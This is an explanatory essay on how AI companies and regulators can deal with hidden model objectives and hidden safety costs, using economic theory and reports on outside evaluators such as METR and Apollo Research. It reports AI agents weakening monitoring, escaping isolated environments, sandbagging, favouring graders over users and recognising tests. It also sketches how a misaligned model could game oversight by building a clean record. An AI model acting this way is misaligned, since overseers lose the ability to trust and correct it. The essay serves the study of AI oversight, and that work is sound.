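A model's awareness that it is being tested can undermine an assessment even when the effect of that awareness is unclear. *Where we are on evaluation awareness* reports that Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, could not fully complete its review of Opus 4.6 because the model's awareness made the results hard to interpret.

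### Economics as a guide

If a company can't estimate the probability from experiments, it might look to economic research on delegation. In *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, the economist Robin Hanson takes a reassuring view. He was responding to the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who feared that increasingly capable AI agents would serve their own ends so effectively that people would eventually lose control.

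Hanson argues that both gains and losses from delegation tend to grow roughly in proportion to the amount delegated. Economists' models typically assume perfectly rational agents, who are as clever as agents can be, and still predict limited losses. He imagines a twelve-year-old monarch who must choose advisers, and doubts that the child would do worse with clever ones than with dull ones. He thinks anyone who expects disaster must explain why AI differs from the cases economists have studied.

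In the budget example, Hanson would presumably question both the 1% and the $5bn. His argument has some force against the idea that a more capable agent must be a worse servant. It is weaker evidence about the worst case because of what the models leave out. Most assume that the principal knows every action the agent could take, just not which one it took. A developer's worst fear is an action that nobody thought of, and a model without such actions can't show that they are harmless. The models also rarely include a principal who reasons less well than the agent, and they usually assume that a court will enforce the contract. They measure what an agent takes while doing the job, which would omit anything it did later with the access it had gained.

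None of this shows that the losses would be large. One can criticize any theory for leaving something out, and adding an unforeseen action to the models would not help much, because the size of the loss would depend directly on how much harm the economist assumed the action could do. The economics of delegation therefore gives little reason to choose between 0.2% and 1%.

Another branch of economics explains why objectives go wrong. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2019), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, compare the reward that a developer sets in training to an employment contract. No contract covers every situation, because the parties can't foresee them all and a court can't verify everything they care about. Human contracts work anyway because law and custom fill the gaps. For example, an employee told to fetch a parcel quickly knows not to knock people over. Law and custom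 don't fill the gaps in a reward function unless the model has learned them.

One result from this literature is that strong rewards for measured tasks can draw an agent's effort away from tasks the principal can't measure, so weaker rewards can be better. A developer that trains a model hard on its audit scores likewise risks worse performance on whatever the audits don't measure.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield also suggest a way to break up pooling. Employers can use education to identify able workers if a degree is much harder for less able people to get. Similarly, a model's willingness to ask for human input could be a sign of good aims if human intervention sets back a misaligned model more. Suppose a faithful model loses one point by asking, because people mostly approve its plans, and a misaligned model loses five, because they overrule it. If a record of asking earns permissions worth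 three points, only the faithful model asks. But if those permissions are worth ten points to the misaligned model, it asks too, and the developer can't tell the two apart. To set the right reward, the developer has to know how much the permissions are worth to a model whose aims are unknown. The misaligned model could also avoid being overruled by asking only about plans it expects people to approve.

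Rauba and colleagues make the broadest claim for applying economics. They consider systems in which one model divides a job among several others and combines the results. The supervising model lacks some of the information its subordinates had, because it can read only a limited amount of text at once and can't inspect their internal computation. Rauba and colleagues argue that if the subordinates also have goals of their own, deception is a rational response to imperfect monitoring, and that developers should use economic tools such as incentives and limits on possible outcomes.

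The argument about information is convincing, and it applies to any company that uses models to monitor other models. The argument about goals rests largely on simulated scenarios in which models faced replacement or a conflict between goals. These scenarios can't show how often deployed models have hidden objectives. Rauba and colleagues identify the conditions under which checking fails but don't estimate how common those conditions are.

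### Spending without knowing the probability

A company could budget for the worst plausible case, which in the example means assuming a probability of 1% and spending $11m. A less extreme approach is to choose the budget it would regret least. The table shows how much more each budget is expected to cost than the best budget for the true probability.

| Budget | Extra cost if the probability is 0.2% | Extra cost if the probability is 1% |
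|---|---|---|
| $0 | $0 | $9.0m |
| $4.7m | $2.5m | $2.5m |
| $5.9m (average of the two probabilities) | $3.2m | $1.6m |
| $11.0m | $7.0m | $0 |

With a budget of $4.7m, the company is never more than $2.5m from the best result, whichever figure is right. The weakness is that someone has to decide which cases are plausible. Adding a 5% case raises the worst-case budget to $27m, and no test can show whether that case belongs on the list. The company is now guessing the range instead of the probability, although this may be easier to defend in public.

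Unannounced checks on real work address a different weakness, that an agent may recognise when it is being tested. If a monitor reads a random selection of finished work and leaves no trace, the agent has no test to recognise, and the checked cases are a fair sample of the rest. Tarre (2026) reports in *OpenAI restores limited access after safety failures* that monitoring real use inside OpenAI revealed behaviour that the company's existing pre-deployment tests had missed.

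They are poorly suited to the $5bn case, however. An agent waiting for a rare opportunity does nothing wrong until the opportunity arrives, so even a perfect reading of its earlier work would find nothing. If the harm is irreversible, a check on finished work then comes too late. The monitor also has to stay intact. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents weakened internal monitoring system*, OpenAI disclosed in October 2026 that its agents had weakened its monitoring, behaviour it could not yet satisfactorily explain.

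A model's internal activity might reveal an objective before the agent acts on it, even if the model behaves perfectly in every test. Companies already use activation probes to choose cases for review. Other tools are meant to translate internal activity into words or push the model towards honesty.

So far these tools have a mixed record. Anthropic found them essential to its agents' success in the 2025 game. In AuditBench, they raised the success rate from 40% to 47% on the easiest group of models but made almost no difference on those trained on example conversations. One tool, meant to make the model more honest, cut the overall rate from 35.5% to 22.3%. The AuditBench results may be compatible with Anthropic's, because the models on which the tools helped were trained on documents, a technique that Sheshadri and colleagues took from the 2025 game.

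A deeper objection is that researchers have tested the tools mostly on objectives they implanted themselves. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) notes that results can vary greatly with how researchers trained the model, and that it is unclear whether a tool that succeeds in these tests would also succeed on behaviour that arises naturally. To find out, a company would need some models with confirmed natural objectives, and if it had such models, it would also know much more about the probability.

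The remaining option is to limit what the agent can affect, whatever its objectives are. Suppose the coding company separates its customers' systems and caps the agent's permissions, so that the worst possible harm is $500m instead of $5bn. If the probability is 0.2%, expected harm falls from $10m to $1m. If it is 1%, the lowest possible total cost falls from $41m to $5m, and the company no longer needs to spend anything on looking for the objective, because the threshold for doing so has risen to 3.3%. The limits are therefore worth $9m a year at a probability of 0.2% and $36m at 1%. If they cost less than $9m a year, the company should adopt them whichever probability is right.

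Limits also protect against incompetence, which makes them easier to justify to people who think hidden objectives are far-fetched. But they prevent agents from doing some useful work, and more of it is lost as agents become more capable. If the limits in the example cost $20m a year in lost business, they would be worth having if the probability were 1% but not if it were 0.2%, so the company would again need to know the probability. Limits can also fail, as when OpenAI's agents got out of environments that were supposed to be isolated.

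The hardest part is keeping the limits in place. Companies normally widen an agent's permissions after a long clean record, but an agent with a hidden objective would try to produce that record. For the limits to work against such an agent, a company needs some other reason to relax them, such as a change that keeps the possible harm below $500m even with the wider permissions.

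## When the agent's costs are hidden

The fifth premise is that the company knows what its agent gives up by complying. Without that figure, the company can't work out how much checking is needed to deter the agent.

### What compliance costs a model

A developer can log most of what its model uses, such as computing time, text generated and calls to outside services, but not what the model would have achieved by breaking a rule, because that never happened.

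An experiment can estimate how much a restriction costs. Suppose the coding company runs 1,000 tasks in an isolated copy of its systems with the agent free to read passwords, and another 1,000 without that access. The agent completes 70% of the tasks with access and 55% without it. If the agent earns $60,000 a day with full access, and its earnings are proportional to its success rate, the restriction seems to cost about $13,000 a day.

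This assumes that the agent tries equally hard in both sets. If it could have completed 67% of the tasks without the passwords, the restriction costs only about $2,600 a day, and the company may lift a useful safeguard to recover work the agent could have done with it in place. Training may have taught the agent to give up when the obvious method is blocked, so this can happen without a hidden objective.

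The company can look for unused ability by training a copy of the model on the restricted tasks and rewarding it for finishing them. If the copy quickly reaches 67%, the ability was probably there all along. If it doesn't improve, the company learns less, because reinforcement learning can only strengthen behaviour that the model sometimes shows. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) considers "diffuse sandbagging", or deliberate underperformance spread over many tasks, and argues that existing safeguards would probably prevent it from causing a catastrophe. It also lists as a limitation that the models' covert capabilities might be stronger than Anthropic believes.

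### Rewarding what can be measured

A developer can also raise the cost of compliance by accident. Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom's *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (1991) explains how, using the case of workers with several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure.

Suppose an engineer writes features and checks them for security. She is happy to work eight hours a day, and the discomfort of working h hours instead is (h − 8)²/2. On a fixed salary, she works eight hours and doesn't mind how she divides them, so she spends four on each task, as her employer asks.

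The employer then adds a bonus of b for each hour's worth of features. If she spends x hours on features and y on security, she now maximises

bx − (x + y − 8)²/2

An hour of either task is equally tiring, but only features earn the bonus. She therefore sets y to zero and x to 8 + b. With a bonus of 2, she works ten hours a day on features and none on security. In this simple version, even a tiny bonus ends her security work, because each hour she spends on it loses her b in pay. Real engineers care about their work, so the shift would be more gradual.

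If the unmeasured task is essential, a fixed salary can be better than any bonus. Holmström and Milgrom also suggested giving the tasks that are easy to measure to one person, with strong rewards, and the rest to another person on a salary. The coding company could train one model to write code that passes tests and have a separate model, which gets no reward for speed, review security.

Chen and colleagues recently measured a similar effect in automated repairs of AI models. Their agents earned scores for reducing one fault at a time. Training improved what the benchmark measured, but all ten repaired models became worse at following instructions, which it didn't measure. The mechanism isn't quite the same, because a model, unlike a worker, has no working day to divide between tasks.

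Stronger training can make this worse. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) reports that the organisation's joint work with OpenAI found that models can increasingly favour their graders' preferences over users' instructions as reinforcement learning continues. The engineer's employer knows the size of the bonus, but a developer that rewards a model for many things at once may not know how much reward the model loses by stopping to check its work.

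### A regulator that does not know the developer's costs

Developers often say that they give up a great deal for safety. In a reply to a critic that Mowshowitz quotes in full, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gives several examples from the past year. The company's filters against biological weapons also block legitimate biologists, and some competitors advertise their looser rules. Anthropic also had Mythos-class models in February but didn't release them generally until June, and Amodei thinks it probably lost much of a several-month lead as a result.

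He gives no amounts, and an outsider would struggle to estimate them. Mowshowitz accepts that the costs were substantial but thinks other considerations forced Anthropic's decision in several cases. If the company would have delayed a release anyway, delaying it for safety added no cost.

In *Regulating a Monopolist with Unknown Costs* (1982), David Baron and Roger Myerson worked out what a regulator should do when only the firm knows its costs. Their method also applies to monitoring AI models. Let q be the coverage a developer provides, in units of ten percentage points, so that q = 10 means its monitor examines everything. Coverage is worth $(10q − q²/2) million to the public. Each unit costs the developer either $1m or $2m, with equal probability, and only the developer knows which. The regulator pays for the monitoring and can't make the developer accept a loss.

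If the regulator knew the developer's cost per unit of coverage, it would add coverage until the next unit was worth no more than it cost. The next unit is worth $(10 − q)m, so a developer with a cost of $1m per unit should provide q = 9, for a payment of $9m. A developer with a cost of $2m per unit should provide q = 8, for $16m.

If the regulator doesn't know the cost and offers both deals, the cheaper developer will claim to be the expensive one. It then provides eight units, which cost it $8m, and keeps the other $8m of the payment. To persuade it to provide nine units instead, the regulator has to let it keep the same $8m, which is called the information rent.

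The rent equals the coverage required of the expensive developer times the $1m difference in cost per unit, so the regulator can reduce the rent by requiring less coverage from that developer. One more unit from the expensive developer brings a net gain of 10 − q − 2, or 8 − q, but raises the cheaper developer's rent by 1. Since the two types of developer are equally likely, the regulator should stop where 8 − q = 1, which gives q = 7 and a rent of $7m.

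| | Developer with a cost of $1m | Developer with a cost of $2m | Average value to the public, after payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator knows the cost | 90% coverage for $9m | 80% coverage for $16m | $36.25m |
| Cost hidden, coverage unchanged | 90% coverage for $17m | 80% coverage for $16m | $32.25m |
| Cost hidden, best available deal | 90% coverage for $16m | 70% coverage for $14m | $32.5m |

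Hidden costs therefore do two kinds of damage. The public overpays the cheaper developer, and it gets less monitoring from the expensive one.

The size of the cut depends on how much the regulator minds the developer's profit, which the example treats as a pure loss. A regulator that valued each dollar of profit at 50 cents would ask the high-cost developer for 75%, and one that valued it at a full dollar would ask for 80%.

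The best offer also depends on how many developers have high costs. If nine in ten had a cost of $1m, the regulator would do best to offer $9m for 90% coverage and turn away any developer that claimed to need more. That would be a mistake if high costs were common, so the regulator still has to estimate how common they are.

### Rules based on what a developer says it can afford

Regulators usually order companies to take precautions at their own expense. Suppose a rule requires 90% coverage from developers that report a cost of $1m a unit and 80% from those that report $2m. Every developer will report $2m, so the regulator gets 80% from all of them and learns nothing about their costs. If developers could plausibly claim a cost of $5m, they would all do so, and the requirement would fall to 50%.

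The regulator would do better to ignore the claims and require 85% from everyone. The table compares these rules by the value of the monitoring minus its true cost, averaged over both kinds of developer.

| Rule | Average net benefit |
|---|---|
| Coverage matched to true costs | $36.25m |
| 85% from everyone | $36.13m |
| Coverage matched to reported costs, if everyone reports $2m | $36.0m |
| Coverage matched to reported costs, if everyone reports $5m | $30.0m |

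A flat rule loses little here because the total changes little with coverage near the optimum. A rule based on what developers say they can afford loses more the more they can exaggerate.

The flat rule has no information rent because the regulator no longer has to offer terms that every developer would accept. It fails if the high-cost developer stops offering a valuable product, or moves it out of the regulator's reach, rather than spend $17m on monitoring. So when a developer says a requirement is too expensive, it matters whether the developer would really withdraw. A developer that earns billions from a model is unlikely to give it up to avoid spending $17m.

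### Checking the bill

If a regulator does want to adjust its demands to costs, it can audit the reported costs. Baron and David Besanko added auditing to the theory in *Regulation, Asymmetric Information, and Auditing* (1984). As in Townsend's model, the regulator should audit the claims worth faking, which here are reports of high costs.

In the first example, a lower-cost developer that lies to get the $16m deal gains $8m. Suppose an audit always reveals the lie, and the regulator then takes back the $8m and adds a $16m fine. Lying stops being profitable once the chance of an audit reaches 8/(8 + 16), or one in three, by the formula from the inspection game. If half of all developers report high costs and each audit costs $1m, auditing a third of those reports costs an average of about $0.17m per developer. The regulator can then return to 90% and 80% coverage with no rent, which raises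 the public's average gain from $32.5m to about $36.1m.

Real audits are less conclusive. Baron and Besanko allowed for costs that vary by chance, so a high bill might reflect either bad luck or a false report. If an audit caught only half of the lies, the regulator would have to audit two-thirds of the high claims.

Jean-Jacques Laffont and Jean Tirole, in *Using Cost Observation to Regulate Firms* (1986), studied a regulator that sees what a firm spent but not how hard the firm tried to spend less. Even if a developer accurately reports that monitoring costs $2m a unit, the regulator can't tell whether the work is difficult or the developer never looked for a cheaper method.

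For example, before Anthropic redesigned its misuse filter, an auditor would have correctly found that the filter was expensive to run. A regulator might then have excused some products from filtering, although a far cheaper design was possible. If the regulator had instead reimbursed Anthropic's full costs, the company would have had less reason to look for a cheaper design.

A fixed payment solves that problem because the developer keeps whatever it saves, but it also gives a large profit to developers whose costs were low from the start. Laffont and Tirole propose offering a choice of contracts. Developers with low costs choose a fixed payment, and those with higher costs choose a smaller fixed payment plus partial reimbursement.

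Differences in cost are another reason not to judge protection by spending. Under the best deal with hidden costs, the developer that covers 90% of its model's activity spends $9m, while the one that covers 70% spends $14m. If a rule required both to spend $14m, the developer with lower costs could monitor all of its model's activity for $10m and would have to label another $4m of work as monitoring to comply.

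Outsiders can instead test protection directly by attacking it. METR's *Updates* reports that in March 2026 one of its staff spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its own agents and found several new vulnerabilities. At $150 an hour, that time would cost about $18,000. The attacker doesn't need to know what the monitor cost. Such a test finds vulnerabilities but doesn't measure recall, and it depends on the developer giving the attacker access.

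### The outside checks now in place

Several outside checks now exist or are planned. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that evaluators have to work inside a company, because many risks depend on the company's procedures as much as on the model. An outsider who tests only the finished model can't tell whether the company monitors every use of the model or how staff respond to an alert.

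| Check | What outsiders can see | Who pays | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk staff see | METR, from its own funds | Customer data, legal advice and model architecture; the public also can't see redacted evidence |
| Four assessors at OpenAI | Selected models, training data and monitoring records | METR funds its own part | Internal messages, and much of what staff know |
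| EU AI Act, for high-risk systems | The supplier's monitoring records | The supplier | Whatever the supplier didn't record |
| White House accord | Whatever the company agrees to show | Not specified | Whatever the company withholds |

The arrangement at Anthropic goes furthest. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have had company hardware, office space and access to internal systems since October 2026. Anthropic can't veto their findings, but it can require certain narrow kinds of redaction. METR can object publicly to these redactions without revealing what they cover. According to the French technology site Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, Anthropic withholds its models' architecture because evaluators may also work for other companies, but it may share the details when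 a question depends on them.

Six evaluators may be too few. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs says in comments published by Global Security Mag that "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". Anthropic had compared its evaluators to the examiners that regulators place inside large banks, and Krell replies that banks get whole teams with decades of practice. He expects six people to spend most of their time just keeping up with the documents.

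He is right about searching for rare faults. At five minutes a record, six people who did nothing else would read about 11,500 records in a month. If they found no faults, the fault rate would probably be below 0.03%, which could still leave hundreds of faults in every few million records. But evaluators can check a company's claims with much less work. Suppose Anthropic says that it monitors everything on a platform. If evaluators pick 300 records at random and find that all were properly monitored, the share that isn't is probably below 1%.

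An outside check can also help before the outsiders read anything. In July, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts for cases where its models had broken into real systems during tests, and disclosed three incidents. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that this search missed some relevant transcripts. Staff found these transcripts, which contained a fourth incident, while collecting material for METR in August. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other incidents as serious.

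### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk report

METR's access has varied from one review to the next. For its review of Anthropic's February 2026 report, METR saw five passages omitted from the public version, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions, according to its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*.

METR's first review of the August report was much more limited. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report and describes the work as "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could veto the review or redact any part of it, but it made no redactions, and METR changed none of its conclusions. Mowshowitz summarises the review as questioning the report's method while affirming that the risk is low. This kind of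 review can find weak reasoning but can't show whether the facts behind it are complete.

A second review, published on 5 November, covered the danger that AI will speed up its own development, and drew on extensive private data. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low. But it questions an important part of Anthropic's conclusion, finding it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

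The evidence is harder for outsiders to judge. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz quotes METR as saying that Anthropic redacted some of the findings that most informed its conclusions about risk. According to a German translation of METR's full report, published on uncutnews.ch, the data METR saw included figures on the computing power used in different areas of training. METR also writes there that the public has to rely on its judgment far more than would be ideal. Anthropic said the redactions were meant to remove confidential information that could help other developers.

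This is a particular problem for hidden costs. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives computing power and training as examples of commercially sensitive information. Evaluators may therefore be able to see what safety costs the company, but regulators and the public will often have to rely on what the evaluators tell them.

### Who pays, and who controls access

METR's *Featured Research* says the nonprofit accepts no payment for its evaluations, though companies have given it access and free use of their models. It raised commitments of about $71m in six months and, according to CNBC (2026), has fewer than 50 full-time staff.

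Anthropic also uses Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture, and pays for that work directly. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1bn over five years in building this capacity. Anthropic's share would average at least $200m a year, far more than METR has raised. Stanciuc (2026) points out in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic itself says pooled or government money would be better.

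An evaluator that takes no money can still depend on a company for access. The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports that METR and Redwood Research stood by their findings on the Hugging Face incident and said that OpenAI's feedback had removed nothing else important to their conclusions. They also acknowledged that worry about discouraging developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents had shaped their decisions on what to write and redact. An evaluator in that position has a hidden reason to avoid a harsh report, because it may lose the next invitation.

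In November, OpenAI agreed terms with four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo Research is sending six people for four months to investigate whether models try to undermine the controls on them. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's alignment tests. METR will study misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run and plans another test of the company's monitors. Goodfire will examine models' internal activity, mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

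OpenAI gives its assessors less access than Anthropic does. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo Research on grounds of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty, and chooses which staff Apollo's team may talk to. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, says in Head Topics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of the assessors can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replies that assessors can ask to speak to other staff and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time.

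Restrictions on talking to staff matter a great deal for hidden costs because logs can show how much computing power a monitor used, but staff know whether a test really needed six weeks or which safeguard a team dropped to meet a deadline. Apollo Research's terms let it publish what employees say only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently (Mowshowitz 2026, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*). If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions, so readers at least know where to be suspicious.

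Staff may also be afraid to talk. CNBC reports that OpenAI dismissed three employees in October for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this.

### Laws and the White House accord

The White House accord of September 2026 is voluntary, and independent evaluation is one of its four measures. The accord is one page long and has no rules for how evaluators should work, so each company can decide what access they get and how they are paid. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* notes that OpenAI presents its new assessments as support for its commitments under the accord. The assessments may well satisfy the accord, although they give evaluators less than the employee-like access that Altman had promised earlier that month.

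Legislation can take some of these choices away from developers. CNBC reports that California has passed two laws, one setting up a framework for independent verification organisations and the other creating a state register of AI auditors. A bill in Congress, the FRONTIER Act, also provides for such organisations. Under the model behind these proposals, the government would license these organisations to test whether companies meet safety criteria. Andrew Freedman, whose nonprofit Fathom developed the model, warns that without government oversight, evaluators that depend on large developers for revenue may start "rubber-stamping stuff".

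Illinois also has an audit law. A developer can't refuse a compulsory audit, but if it chooses and pays the auditor, it can still favour a lenient one. An auditor that could lose its licence for careless work would have a reason to resist pressure to be lenient.

The European Union's AI Act relies more on suppliers. Once its rules for high-risk systems apply, suppliers will have to collect and analyse data on how those systems perform after sale. High-risk uses include hiring, education and law enforcement, so the duty probably won't cover most of a developer's internal coding agents. Authorities will be able to order corrections or a recall, but they will start from records that the supplier designed and paid for.

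The Act avoids one of the traps described above. Kretschmer and colleagues explain that its duties grow with the risk a system creates, so a supplier can't reduce them just by claiming that monitoring is expensive. The supplier does gain by understating the risk, but a regulator can check that claim against the system's uses and the incidents it causes. This is usually easier than finding out what the supplier could have afforded.
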